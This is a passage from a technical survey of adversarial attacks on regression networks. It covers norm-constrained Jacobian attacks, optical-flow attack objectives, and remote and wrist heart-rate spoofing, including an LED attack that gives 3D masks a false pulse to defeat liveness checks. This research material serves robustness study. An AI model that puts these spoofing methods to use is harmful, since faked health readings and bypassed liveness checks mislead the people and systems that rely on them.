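| Input norm, output norm | Best perturbation | In the example | Heart and breathing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, L2 | Top right singular vector of J | (0.41, −0.28, −0.05) | +2.15, +1.12 |
| L2, L∞ | Row with the largest L2 norm, rescaled | (0.44, −0.22, 0.11) | +2.29, +0.55 |
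| L∞, L∞ | Signs of the row with the largest L1 norm | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | +3.5, 0 |
| L1, L1 | Whole budget on the column with the largest L1 norm | (0.5, 0, 0) | +2.0, +0.5 |
| L1, L2 | Whole budget on the column with the largest L2 norm | (0.5, 0, 0) | +2.0, +0.5 |
| L1, L∞ | Whole budget on the column with the largest single entry | (0.5, 0, 0) | +2.0, +0.5 |

In the first row, the permitted perturbations form a ball, which J turns into an ellipse of output changes. The top right singular vector of J is the input direction that J maps to the longest axis of the ellipse. It is also the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. In the example, J stretches this vector by a factor of 4.86, so a perturbation of length 0.5 in this direction changes the outputs by a combined length of 2.43. Attacking heart rate alone would move heart rate slightly further, but the combined change would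 be 2.36.

### Signs, protected features and scaling

The solutions again come in opposite pairs, and the two perturbations in a pair can have very different effects on accuracy. Adding the singular-vector perturbation increases the two errors from 2 and 1 to about 4.2 and 2.1, while subtracting it nearly eliminates them, leaving −0.2 and −0.1. Gupta and colleagues therefore run the network on both and keep the one whose output is farther from the true value. If several rows or columns tie for the largest norm, they test those candidates as well.

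This check chooses between directions but can't improve them. Suppose the true breathing rate were 17 and the model underestimated it by 1. The better of the two singular-vector perturbations would then give a combined error of 4.16, while another perturbation within the same budget would give 4.33. The attack misses this stronger perturbation because its directions were computed as if the starting error were zero. A linear model with one output doesn't have this problem.

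An attacker may also need to leave some features unchanged, such as an airline's name in a table of flights. Setting the changes to those features to zero after computing the attack wastes budget. If the L2 attack on heart rate can't change the first feature, deleting that part of the perturbation leaves a rise of only 0.55 bpm, while solving the problem again with just the other two features gives 1.12 bpm. Gupta and colleagues exclude the fixed features with a mask, a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each feature the attacker may change and a 0 for the rest.

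They also scale the budget to the data by limiting ‖Σ^(−1/2)δ‖_p, where Σ is usually the covariance matrix of the inputs. If Σ is diagonal, this divides each feature's change by its standard deviation. For example, if the houses in a table have a standard deviation of 2 km for distance and 30 m² for floor area, an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows changes of up to 0.2 km and 3 m². With a full covariance matrix and an L2 budget, moving two features together uses less of the budget if they usually rise together. The attack stays the same, with JΣ^(1/2) in place of J. With a mask, the matrix is JDΣ^(1/2)D.

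### Tests on tables with one output

Gupta and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets, using networks that predicted a power plant's hourly electricity output, the quality of red wine, the age of abalone (a shellfish) and the arrival time of flights. The table shows results for an L2 budget of 0.1. "Change" is the average distance from the clean prediction, and the noise column gives the largest change from Gaussian, uniform or binary noise of the same L2 size.

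| Dataset | Mean error, clean | Mean error, attacked | Change from noise | Change from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.0064 | 0.0103 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 |
| Wine | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Abalone | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Flight arrival | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0027 | 0.0118 |

The attack moved predictions about 2 to 14 times as far as noise did, and it more than doubled the error on flights. Noise never raised the mean error by more than about 4%. Noise improved some predictions and worsened others, whereas the sign check kept the attack from improving many.

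Gupta and colleagues then tried to refine the attack with projected gradient steps on the real network, starting from the linearised solution. For L2 output errors, this gave only a "marginal improvement", so a single linear approximation was apparently good enough for these networks.

All four networks have a single output, however. Their Jacobians have one row, and the L1, L2 and L∞ norms of a single number all equal its absolute value. The L2 attack therefore reduces to one step along the input gradient, tried in both directions, and the L∞ attack reduces to FGSM, also tried in both directions. The experiments support the linear approximation and the comparison with noise, but they can't show which output norm works best or whether refinement would matter more with many outputs.

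The masking results also suggest that the linear solution wasn't always the worst case. Protecting the categorical features made almost no difference on the abalone and flight data, but on the wine data, attacking only 8 of the 11 features moved predictions slightly further than attacking all 11 (0.13 compared with 0.12). An exact search for the largest change would never do worse with more features, because the restricted perturbation would still be available.

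### Convex programming and its limits

Balda and colleagues derived a similar attack three years earlier, as part of a framework that also covers classifiers. They approximate each attack with a simpler optimisation problem that they can solve directly or nearly so. For regression, they measure the output error with the L2 norm and linearise the model. If r is the vector of clean residuals, the attacker maximises

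2rᵀJδ + ‖Jδ‖₂²  subject to  ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Maximising this quadratic expression is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Assuming that r is close to zero removes the first term. The solution for an L2 budget is then the top singular vector. For an L1 budget, the solution changes only the input whose column has the largest L2 norm, which is a single pixel in a grey-scale image. A colour pixel has three values, so Balda and colleagues also group the inputs and look for the group that increases the objective most.

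The simplified problem is still NP-hard under an L∞ budget. The best perturbation lies at a corner of the permitted box, where every feature changes by the full ε. The box for the two-output model has only eight corners, and testing them all gives (0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which changes the outputs by a combined length of 3.91. With 100 features, the box would have about 10³⁰ corners.

Balda and colleagues use a greedy method instead. They sort the columns of J by length and start with the longest. They then add or subtract each remaining column, choosing the sign that makes it point in roughly the same direction as the running total. In the example, this gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and a combined change of 3.5, about 10% below the best. The method is fast but isn't guaranteed to find the best answer.

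Another difficulty is that a large model's Jacobian J may not fit in memory. A network that maps one 680 by 480 pixel colour image to another has almost a million inputs and a million outputs, so J has nearly a trillion entries. To avoid storing J, Balda and colleagues also linearise the loss. Backpropagation computes the loss gradient 2Jᵀr directly, and the best L∞ step is then the FGSM step. They compute the gradient at a randomly shifted input to avoid a zero gradient.

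Power iteration can find the singular vector without storing J either, since it only needs the products Jv and Jᵀu. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, extend the idea to other norms. If u = Jv is the current output change, the weight on output i is proportional to

sign(uᵢ) · |uᵢ|^(q−1)

With q = 1, all outputs that change get weights of the same size. With q = 2, the weights are proportional to the changes, and as q grows further, the weight concentrates on the output that changes most. Roth and colleagues show that projected gradient steps on the linearised model become this power iteration when the step size is very large.

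Under an L∞ budget, power iteration can get stuck at a suboptimal perturbation. In the two-output example with q = 2, it stays at the greedy answer if it starts there, and it also stays at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the combined change is only 2.5. Only some starting points lead to the best change of 3.91, so random starts are useful even when the model is exactly linear.

### Autoencoders and colourisation

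Balda and colleagues attacked three models with many outputs: two autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and a network that adds colour to grey-scale photographs. One autoencoder worked on MNIST digits and the other on CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the output, averaged over 20 images. PSNR falls by 10 decibels when the mean squared error grows tenfold.

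In the example shown, the MNIST autoencoder removed random noise from a digit but couldn't remove the adversarial perturbation. The one-step singular-vector attack and its L∞ counterpart did about as well on this network as attacks that recomputed the gradient several times. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder resisted changes to a single pixel, but an attack on 100 pixels, nearly a tenth of the image, did much more harm than random changes to the same number of pixels.

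The colourisation network was far more vulnerable. Repeating the linear approximation at each of several steps brought its PSNR more than 10 decibels lower than a single step did, so the squared error was over ten times as large. Gupta and colleagues' finding that refinement adds little therefore doesn't hold for every network. A single-step attack can badly underestimate the possible damage to a large network with a strongly curved output.

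An autoencoder's result also depends on the reference value, which is the original image even though the network receives an altered one. An autoencoder that copied its input perfectly would therefore reproduce the perturbation and appear to make an error. For colourisation, the true colours are usually unknown, so the attacker has to use the clean prediction as the reference. All of these attacks aimed to increase squared error, so they don't show whether another loss would have worked better.

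### Optical flow

Researchers have compared losses more directly on optical flow. An optical flow network takes two frames of a video and estimates how far each pixel has moved horizontally and vertically. For a frame of 1242 by 375 pixels, a typical size in the KITTI driving dataset, the network produces more than 930,000 outputs.

Let fᵢ be the predicted motion at pixel i, tᵢ the reference or target motion, and N the number of pixels. Three common objectives are:

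Average end-point error = (1/N) Σ ‖fᵢ − tᵢ‖₂

Mean squared error = (1/N) Σ ‖fᵢ − tᵢ‖₂²

Cosine similarity = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ · tᵢ) / (‖fᵢ‖₂ ‖tᵢ‖₂)

The gradient of the end-point error with respect to a pixel's predicted motion has the same size at every pixel where the error isn't zero. With squared error, its size is proportional to the pixel's error. With cosine similarity, its size is sin θ/‖fᵢ‖₂, where θ is the angle between the predicted motion fᵢ and the motion it is compared with. Cosine similarity therefore gives more weight to pixels whose predicted motion is slow, and it does not measure errors in speed.

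Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, used cosine similarity for the first attack on optical flow networks. They designed a small coloured patch that, when pasted into both frames, would reverse the predicted direction of motion. They had true motion for only 200 KITTI training examples, so they used the network's predictions on unpatched frames as the reference, which let them train the patch on about 32,000 unlabelled frames. A patch covering 0.1% of the image raised FlowNetC's end-point error from 14.56 to 29.07 pixels, but SpyNet's only from 20.26 to 20.59. The cosine objective can therefore cause large end-point errors, although it doesn't measure them.

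Like squared error, this objective is flat at the clean prediction, where the angle is zero. The patch avoids this problem because pasting it into the frames usually changes the prediction before the first step.

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, tested all three objectives with the same attack, PCFA. PCFA changes every pixel of both frames, within an L2 budget, to move the predicted motion towards a chosen target. It adds a large penalty to the loss when the perturbation exceeds the budget and minimises the total with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from earlier gradients.

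They attacked a network called RAFT, with a budget equal to an average change of 0.5% of the colour range. One target was no motion anywhere, and the other was the exact reverse of the clean prediction. They kept colours valid either by clipping them or by using the tanh substitution from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table gives the average distance from the target in pixels, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

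| Objective | No motion, clipping | No motion, tanh | Reversed motion, clipping | Reversed motion, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-point error | 3.76 | 3.54 | 22.48 | 18.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 32.37 | 32.37 | 129.44 | 86.00 |

With squared error, the distances from the no-motion target were 10.51 and 7.46 pixels, two to three times as far as with the end-point error. Cosine similarity failed on this target because a zero-length vector has no direction, so the perturbation never changed from its starting value.

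The cosine attack also did badly on the reversed target. Since it left the prediction unchanged in the no-motion test, the clean motion must have averaged 32.37 pixels. The reversed target is twice that distance from the clean prediction, at 64.74 pixels, so both cosine attacks ended further from the target than the clean prediction was. They changed the predicted motion a great deal, but the objective did not control its speed.

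The comparison somewhat favours the end-point error, because Schmalfuss and colleagues also used it to score the attacks. An attacker who cares only about direction might rank the attacks differently. The optimiser matters too. When both attacks used the end-point error, PCFA got closer to the no-motion target than iterated FGSM on all five networks tested. At larger budgets, iterated FGSM could move predictions about as far from their original values as PCFA did, but not as close to the target. The two attacks limited different norms, so their budgets didn't match exactly.

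### When a few pixels dominate

Squared error can concentrate an attack on pixels that already have large errors. Suppose one pixel has an error of 20 and nine others have errors of 1. The first pixel gets 20/29, or about 69%, of the total weight in the gradient. The attack may therefore push this pixel's error from 20 to 25 instead of disturbing the other nine. This makes sense if large errors matter most, but not if the attacker wants as many wrong pixels as possible. The end-point error would give the first pixel only 10% of the weight, although a pixel that is unusually sensitive to the input could still dominate the gradient because its rows of the Jacobian have large entries.

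*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) tried to spread the attack more evenly. In image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, PGD can keep raising the cross-entropy of pixels it has already flipped while leaving others correct. An earlier attack, SegPGD, gives misclassified pixels less weight, but a regression model has no clear line between a correct and an incorrect pixel.

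CosPGD uses a continuous weight instead. If Lᵢ is the loss at pixel i and cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the prediction and the reference after a softmax, the two versions are:

Untargeted: maximise Σ cᵢ · Lᵢ

Targeted: minimise Σ (1 − cᵢ) · Lᵢ

The untargeted attack gives more weight to pixels that are still close to the reference, and the targeted attack gives more weight to those still far from the target. Unlike Ranjan and colleagues' objective, this one also includes an ordinary loss, so it can account for speed.

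A targeted test on RAFT used PGD and CosPGD to push the predicted motion towards zero everywhere, within an L∞ budget of 8/255. On KITTI, the two attacks were almost level after five steps, at 14.4 pixels from the target for PGD and 14.3 for CosPGD. After 40 steps, PGD was 7.3 pixels away and CosPGD 4.8. On the simpler of two versions of Sintel, a dataset of scenes from an animated film, PGD was 2.8 pixels away after 40 steps and CosPGD 1.6.

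The advantage disappeared when the attack was untargeted. The two attacks caused similar average end-point errors, but PGD changed a few pixels drastically while CosPGD made milder changes over a larger area. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that both patterns can raise the average equally. Balancing the pixels therefore helps when the attacker wants to match a target everywhere, but not necessarily when they only want a large average error.

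Results for removing blur from photographs were also mixed. Against a network called NAFNet, ten steps of CosPGD lowered the PSNR from 32.87 to 6.68, and PGD lowered it to 8.66. After 20 steps, the gap was only 0.14, and on two other networks the attacks were almost equal throughout.

Agnihotri and colleagues also found that CosPGD and PCFA performed about equally under an L2 budget. This is weak evidence that the attacks are equally strong, because neither moved the prediction much in most of these tests. On RAFT with the no-motion target, for example, they moved the KITTI predictions by less than 4 pixels, leaving them 29.09 and 29.17 pixels from the target. Schmalfuss and colleagues had come within 3.54 pixels of the target with PCFA on a different part of the same dataset.

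The softmax is also an odd choice for motion. The softmax of two numbers depends only on their difference, so a motion of (10, 10) gives the same result as no motion. If the target is no motion, the formula would give that pixel a weight of zero in the targeted attack, even though its motion is 14 pixels from the target.

### Depth and disparity

A depth map has one number per pixel, so the end-point error becomes the absolute error between the predicted and true depth. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* uses this objective in a 2025 test on 648 indoor images, running PGD for ten steps with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

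The benchmark *DispBench* (2025) makes it easier to run such attacks in a standard way. It covers models that estimate disparity, the shift of each point between two camera views, which software can use to calculate depth. It supports FGSM, iterated FGSM, PGD and CosPGD under several norms. *RobustSpring* (2025) covers optical flow and stereo vision but tests image corruptions instead of optimised attacks.

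When a model predicts a single number per pixel, the softmax in CosPGD always returns 1 if it is applied to each pixel separately, as in the published formula. Every pixel then has a cosine similarity of 1, so the untargeted attack is identical to PGD. The targeted loss is zero everywhere and therefore provides no gradient.

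## How are heart-rate estimators attacked?

The example heart-rate model computes heart rate directly from three features. Real estimators often first recover a pulse waveform from light, then measure how fast it repeats. Gradients pass easily through the first step but often not through the second, so the best-documented attacks target the waveform.

### From light to beats per minute

Blood absorbs light, so skin reflects slightly less of it each time a heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels near the surface. Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures this rhythm. A smartwatch shines an LED, usually green, into the wrist and records how much light comes back. Remote PPG works from a distance, using a camera to track the colour of a face. The colour changes are too small to see, typically less than 1% of a pixel's intensity (Zhou, Paruchuri et al., 2025, *Editing Physiological Signals in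 Videos Using Latent Representations*).

In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues attacked RPNet, a neural network that estimates a person's pulse from video of their face. RPNet takes clips of 135 frames (1.5 seconds), each frame 64 pixels square, and outputs one number per frame. Software joins the outputs from overlapping clips into a pulse waveform for the whole video. It then applies a Fourier transform to 30 seconds of the waveform at a time to measure the strength of each frequency, and takes the strongest as the heart rate, so a peak at 1.2 cycles per second means 72 bpm.

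Picking the strongest frequency leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. Suppose the spectrum has a peak of height 1.0 at 72 bpm and another of height 0.8 at 120 bpm. A perturbation that shrinks the first to 0.91 and raises the second to 0.90 has almost succeeded, but the reading is still 72. A tiny further change makes it jump to 120. Because the reading is constant between such jumps, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as it is for a rounded output. The last stage is in effect a classifier whose classes are frequencies. For a 30-second window, these frequencies are 2 bpm apart unless the software pads or interpolates the spectrum.

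The waveform has no such jumps, so Speth and colleagues chose a sine wave with the frequency they wanted and changed the video until RPNet's waveform matched it. This is a targeted attack on a regression model with 135 outputs per clip.

### The momentum attack, step by step

They used the momentum version of iterated FGSM that Dong and colleagues had introduced for classifiers. The attack starts from the unaltered clip, with the running total of gradients at zero, and repeats three steps 50 times:

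1. Run RPNet on the current clip and compute the gradient, with respect to every colour value in every frame, of a loss J that compares the waveform with the target sine wave.
2. Divide this gradient by its L1 norm and add it to the running total, after shrinking the old total by a tenth.
3. Move every colour value by a fiftieth of a brightness level against the sign of the total, which lowers the loss.

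The perturbation budget is one level on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.4% of the range. The attack takes 50 steps, each a fiftieth of the budget, so the perturbation can't exceed the budget and doesn't need to be clipped. A colour value changes by the full budget only if all 50 steps move it in the same direction.

With a decay factor of 0.9, a gradient from ten steps earlier still has about 35% of its original weight. The running total can therefore carry the attack past a shallow local minimum even if new gradients point the other way for a step or two.

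Many of the resulting changes are fractions of a brightness level, which ordinary 8-bit video can't store. Speth and colleagues don't mention rounding, so they may have assumed for their digital results that the attacker can feed fractional values straight into the network.

They also never specify the loss J. With this many outputs, the choice could affect the result. Squared error would penalise a waveform with the right rhythm but the wrong height. Negative Pearson correlation, which other researchers had used to train a similar pulse network, compares only the shape and ignores height and average level. Since heart rate doesn't depend on the waveform's height, correlation would leave more of the budget for changing the rhythm.

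Both losses are still stricter than they need to be. Two identical sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart have a correlation of about zero over whole cycles, although they give the same heart rate. An attacker who cared only about the reading could instead maximise the power at the target frequency f,

P(f) = |Σ ŷₜ · e^(−2πift)|²

where ŷₜ is the waveform's value at time t. This is smooth and ignores the timing of the beats. Subtracting the power of the strongest competing frequency would give a margin like the one for a classifier. But the attacker would have to compute it over the full 30 seconds, because a 1.5-second clip lasts only one beat at 40 bpm. With a sine-wave target, each clip simply gets its own piece of the wave.

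### Making the attack look like a lamp

The unrestricted attack can independently change each of the roughly 1.66 million colour values in a clip. A person with a lamp has much less control, so Speth and colleagues added three constraints.

The light must be uniform, so the attack averages the gradient over all the pixels in a frame, which leaves one value per colour channel per frame, or 405 per clip. The researchers expected this to weaken the attack only slightly, because many older pulse methods also average the colour of the skin.

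The light can't be negative, since a lamp can brighten a face but not darken it. After updating the running total, the attack sets any positive entry to zero, so each step either brightens a frame or leaves it unchanged, and no step can undo an earlier one.

Finally, the attacker can't know the subject's pulse. The ordinary digital attack computes gradients on the video it alters, so it can adapt to the timing of the person's heartbeat. To remove this advantage, the researchers ran the uniform, brightening-only attack on a separate set of videos and plotted the colour changes in red, green and blue. A straight line fitted them reasonably well. The researchers discarded the outliers and made a signal that moves back and forth along the line as a sine wave at the target frequency. The same signal works for any person, and the attacker doesn't need to compute new gradients.

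### Results on recorded video

The digital test used videos of 11 people from a public dataset, DDPM, and 12 target rates from 20 to 240 bpm in steps of 20. A pulse oximeter clipped to the finger measured the true heart rate. Before the attack, RPNet's mean absolute error was 2.09 bpm.

| Constraints | Error from true rate (bpm) | Distance from target (bpm) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.80 | 0.00 | 99.9% |
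| Uniform light | 67.80 | 0.00 | 99.9% |
| Uniform, brightening only | 67.80 | 0.00 | 99.9% |
| Uniform, pulse unknown | 72.80 | 5.00 | 99.9% |
| All three | 62.96 | 5.06 | 92.9% |

The attacker had almost complete control over the estimated heart rate, which was on average only 5 bpm from the chosen target even under all three constraints. Speth and colleagues compare the resulting error of nearly 63 bpm with a clean error of 0.06 bpm, but the 0.06 comes from their other set of videos. The correct comparison is with the clean error on the same videos, which was 2.09 bpm.

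Because the attack hit every target, the 67.80 bpm error is just the average distance between the targets and the true heart rates. For someone whose true rate is 90 bpm, hitting all 12 targets gives an average error of 66.7 bpm, whichever model is attacked. If the targets had all been 10 bpm from the true rate, the same attack would have produced an error of 10 bpm. The distance between the model's prediction and the target is a better measure of the attacker's control.

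The first three rows are also identical because a budget of one level was enough for a perfect score. A smaller budget might have shown how much restricting the attacker to uniform or brightening-only light weakens the attack. The experiment did not include random noise of the same size, although noise would be very unlikely to produce a chosen heart rate repeatedly.

### Closer to the target than to the truth

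Speth and colleagues only require an attack to move the reading closer to the target than to the true rate. If the true rate is 70 bpm and the target is 120, any reading above 95 counts as a success. That includes 96, which is 24 bpm below the target, and 240, which is 120 bpm above it.

This rule distorts the comparison between the last two rows of the table. When the light was uniform and the pulse unknown, the error from the true rate was 72.80 bpm, exactly the sum of 67.80 and the average miss of 5.00. This is possible only if essentially every miss overshot the target, landing further from the true rate than the target was. An overshoot of any size counts as a success, so the success rate stayed at 99.9%.

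Adding the brightening-only constraint had the opposite effect. If every miss had fallen between the true rate and the target, the error from the true rate would have been 67.80 − 5.06 = 62.74 bpm. It was 62.96 bpm, so almost all the misses must have fallen short of the target. Some ended up closer to the true rate than to the target and counted as failures.

The brightening-only attack succeeded less often than the attack without that constraint, but it had fewer large misses. Its root mean square distance from the target was 6.47 bpm, compared with 12.76 bpm for the other attack. An attacker who wanted to show a particular heart rate might well prefer the brightening-only attack.

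Under this rule, an attack that does nothing can also count as a success. The targets are 20 bpm apart, so every true rate in this range is within 10 bpm of one. If the true rate is 79 and the target is 80, an unaltered reading of 80 counts as a success. Speth and colleagues don't give a success rate for unattacked videos, which would have shown how often this happens. Conversely, a perfect attack fails when the true rate equals the target, because the reading is then equally close to both. This probably explains the missing 0.1% in the first three rows.

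### An LED under the chin

For the physical test, Speth and colleagues placed a coloured LED just below a person's chin, out of the camera's view. A small computer varied the LED's colour along the line from the digital experiments. They recorded five two-minute videos of each of four people, one without the attack and one for each target rate (40, 120, 200 and 300 bpm).

The attack was also tested on two older methods, CHROM and POS, which combine the red, green and blue signals using fixed rules instead of a trained neural network. The colours of the light came from attacks on RPNet, so this was a transfer attack for CHROM and POS.

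| Method | Clean error (bpm) | Error under attack (bpm) | Distance from target (bpm) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPNet | 0.06 | 26.90 | 84.22 | 29.8% |
| POS | 0.07 | 102.82 | 8.26 | 93.0% |
| CHROM | 0.16 | 2.69 | 108.55 | 5.9% |

The attack worked far better on POS than on RPNet, the network it came from. RPNet resisted the 40 bpm target, and at 300 bpm the light only added weak noise to its waveform. It was vulnerable at 120 and 200 bpm, where attacks tended to either succeed or fail completely. This is expected of a method that reports the tallest peak, since the false pulse does not affect the reading until it becomes stronger than the real one. In a separate demonstration with a target of 180 bpm, the researchers moved the LED closer to the face every 30 seconds, and the reading switched to the false rate after 60 seconds.

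The 300 bpm target, which is outside the normal range for a human heart, also inflates RPNet's average distance from the target. If a person's true rate is 70 bpm and the attack doesn't change the reading, this target adds 57.5 bpm to an average over four targets. The 84.22 bpm average is therefore a poor measure of how close the attack came at plausible heart rates.

CHROM's resistance seems to come largely from a filter that removes frequencies below 42 and above 240 bpm. Without the filter, its error under attack rose from 2.69 to 86.26 bpm. The filter's position also mattered, since moving it to the end of the calculation gave an error of 36.28 bpm. But filtering out impossible heart rates can't be the whole explanation, because CHROM also partly resisted the 120 and 200 bpm targets, which are within the permitted range. Speth and colleagues suggest that CHROM's way of combining colours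 helped too.

The physical test does not show how much the gradients contributed. They determined the colour of the light, while the attacker chose its rhythm directly. A comparison with an ordinary white LED flickering at the same rate would have shown whether the colour made a difference. The test also used only four people and a weak light whose distance from the face mattered greatly, so the exact error rates may not carry over to other settings.

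The same LED also created a convincing pulse on a 3D-printed mask, which matters because some face-recognition systems use a pulse to check that a person is alive. For this test, Speth and colleagues used a stricter definition of success: the reading had to be within 2 bpm of the target. RPNet met it 100% of the time, POS 99.2% and CHROM 75.0%. CHROM's average distance from the target was 46.08 bpm, so the quarter of its readings that failed must have missed by roughly 180 bpm on average. That would fit a failure at the 300 bpm target, which its filter removes.

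A mask is an easier target than a face because it has no pulse of its own to interfere with the light. As a possible defence, *Hallucinated Heartbeats* proposes training estimators to produce a normal waveform only for living people and an easily detected one, such as a signal with a flat spectrum, for anything else.

### Relighting and physical interference

More recent work has tried to make the change in lighting look natural. *Lighting is Unreliable* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced ALERT, a method that alters the lighting in a recorded video. One module estimates how the light varies across the face and over time. Another predicts a slightly different pattern of light that should mislead a heart-rate estimator, and a third re-renders the video with that lighting.

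On two public datasets, ALERT misled 11 heart-rate methods and outperformed every attack it was compared with, which is much broader evidence than a test on one network. However, ALERT is a digital attack that requires access to the video after the camera records it, while the LED attack requires access only to the scene. Lighting changes can also help an estimator. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) relit videos to make heart-rate measurements more accurate.

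*Oulu Remote-Photoplethysmography Physical Domain Attacks Database (ORPDAD)* (Savic and Zhao, 2024) presents the first dataset with a wide range of physical attacks on remote PPG. Savic and Zhao divided the attacks into illumination, movement and concealment, and tested them on both hand-designed methods and neural networks, including transformers and self-supervised models. The database lets researchers compare methods under the same physical conditions. But an attacker doesn't need gradients to carry out these attacks, and a model that does well against them could still be vulnerable to an optimised perturbation.

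### Editing a pulse to protect privacy

A face video can reveal a person's heart rate without their consent, and the heart rate may reveal something about their health or stress. Someone who wants to share a video but hide this information has the same optimisation problem as an attacker, which is to change the video as little as possible while making the estimated heart rate wrong.

Chen, Liao and Wu (2022), in *PulseEdit*, solved it without attacking any particular heart-rate model. They divide the face into 36 overlapping regions and measure how the average colour of each region varies over time. They then look for one colour change per frame, δ, that minimises

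−(1/M) · Σ ρ(Sᵢ,c + δc, Tc) + λ · (1/N) · ‖δ‖₂²

Here Sᵢ,c is the signal from region i and colour channel c with slow drift removed, T is the target signal, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. M is the number of regions, N is the number of frames, and λ sets the penalty on large changes. The Adam optimiser takes 200 gradient steps to find δ. The target is a sine wave with added noise if the attack is meant to give the video a false heart rate, or random noise if it is meant to hide the pulse.

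PulseEdit also handles fractional brightness changes. If a skin pixel needs to increase by 0.3 levels, it raises the pixel by one level with a probability of 30% and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Over 10,000 such pixels, the average increase will typically be within about 0.005 levels of the target. This works because heart-rate methods combine information from many pixels.

Chen and colleagues tested PulseEdit against five estimators: CHROM, POS, another signal-processing method and two neural networks. They used 60 videos of ten people who were sitting still, talking or moving their heads. With λ below 0.5, hiding the pulse led to errors of more than 10 bpm. When they set a false rate of 120 bpm, the estimates were within 1 bpm of it on uncompressed video and within 10 bpm after compression. All five estimators gave similar results, probably because PulseEdit puts the false pulse into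 the skin colour they all rely on, so it doesn't need to exploit the weaknesses of one network.

The edits were hard to see but easy for software to detect. On uncompressed frames, two detectors for hidden data in images scored above 0.99 at distinguishing edited frames from originals, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because raising pixel values at random had left unnatural differences between neighbouring pixels. Video compression hid many of these traces but preserved some of the false pulse.

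PulseEdit, a privacy tool, can also serve as an attack. Chen and colleagues used it to add a false pulse to videos of people wearing 3D masks, which reduced one liveness detector's score from 0.77 to 0.31. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate the edited masks as more alive than real faces.

Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network, PhysioLatent, to edit the pulse in a video so that it matches a heart rate requested in text. Its training loss rewards visual quality and correlation with a sine wave, and penalizes the distance between the target frequency and the strongest frequency in the spectrum. If implemented as written, that penalty has the same gradient problem as the heart-rate reading. A smooth substitute, such as the average frequency weighted by a sharpened power spectrum, would avoid it. A state-of-the-art estimator's readings of the edited videos differed from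 the requested heart rates by 10.00 bpm on average.

A large error alone doesn't guarantee privacy. If an editor always added 50 bpm to the true rate, the error would be large, but anyone who knew the rule could subtract 50 to recover the true rate. A fixed target, such as 120 bpm for everyone, is safer because the reading no longer depends on the person's real pulse. A better test than the size of the error would measure how much someone could still infer about the true rate.

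### How much is known about wrist sensors?

There appears to be no published gradient attack on a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Evidence from camera-based estimators may not carry over, because the signals and the attacker's access to them differ. A wrist sensor sits against the skin and supplies its own light. Many sensors also subtract ambient light, which weakens an attack with an external LED.

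PGD can also be applied to models that estimate blood pressure from wearable-sensor signals, including PPG. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2024) did this in *PITN* to improve the estimates. They used the altered signals as extra training data because calibrated measurements from each person are scarce.

The most direct test on commercial watches used no gradients. In *Liquid Crystal Mimics Your Heart*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) put a small liquid crystal panel in front of the sensor. The panel varies how much of the sensor's own light returns to it, imitating the effect of blood moving through skin. Because the light comes from the sensor, subtracting ambient light doesn't remove the fake signal. The researchers describe the panel's control voltage with three bell-shaped curves per heartbeat. An evolutionary search tries many settings for these curves, keeps those that produce the most realistic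 pulse and varies them further, for up to 300 rounds.

The tests covered Apple and Huawei smartwatches, a Samsung phone, a medical pulse oximeter and two health apps. For heart rate, an attack counted as successful if the reading was within 5% of the intended value, and the reported overall success rate was 90.0%. In successful attacks, the readings were typically about 2% from the target. The 5% criterion is stricter than requiring a reading to be closer to the target than to the true value, and the tests used finished products instead of a research model.

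But the panel replaces the real pulse with a fake one. The attacker either places it between the wrist and the sensor or attaches skin-coloured tape so that the watch behaves as if someone were wearing it. The attack isn't limited to small perturbations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a slight change to a genuine signal would also fool the watch. The researchers regard purely digital attacks on mainstream products as impractical because these attacks usually require deep access to the device's software, such as permission to rewrite sensor data.

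The design of the estimator would affect a gradient attack too. *Pixel Watch* (Roggen, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes the neural network in Google's Pixel Watch 2, which combines ten optical signals with motion-sensor data. The network assigns probabilities to 94 heart-rate bins, each 2 bpm wide, and the software interpolates between them to give a reading. An attacker with the network's parameters could differentiate the bin scores directly, without going through a pulse waveform. The watch's mean absolute error during exercise was 2.18 bpm, but Roggen and colleagues did not test its accuracy under attack.

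## What damage have these attacks done to driving and forecasting models?

People and machines act on steering angles and forecasts, so the harm from an attack depends on both the size of the error and its consequences. Most studies of these models measure only the size, and the size they report depends heavily on the attack objective.

### One steering task attacked in two ways

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* covers attacks on the same task as both classification and regression, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. The data comes from a competition run by the online education company Udacity and consists of 33,608 road images, each with the steering angle at that moment. The researchers trained one version of a network called Epoch to predict the angle and another to predict only left, straight or right.

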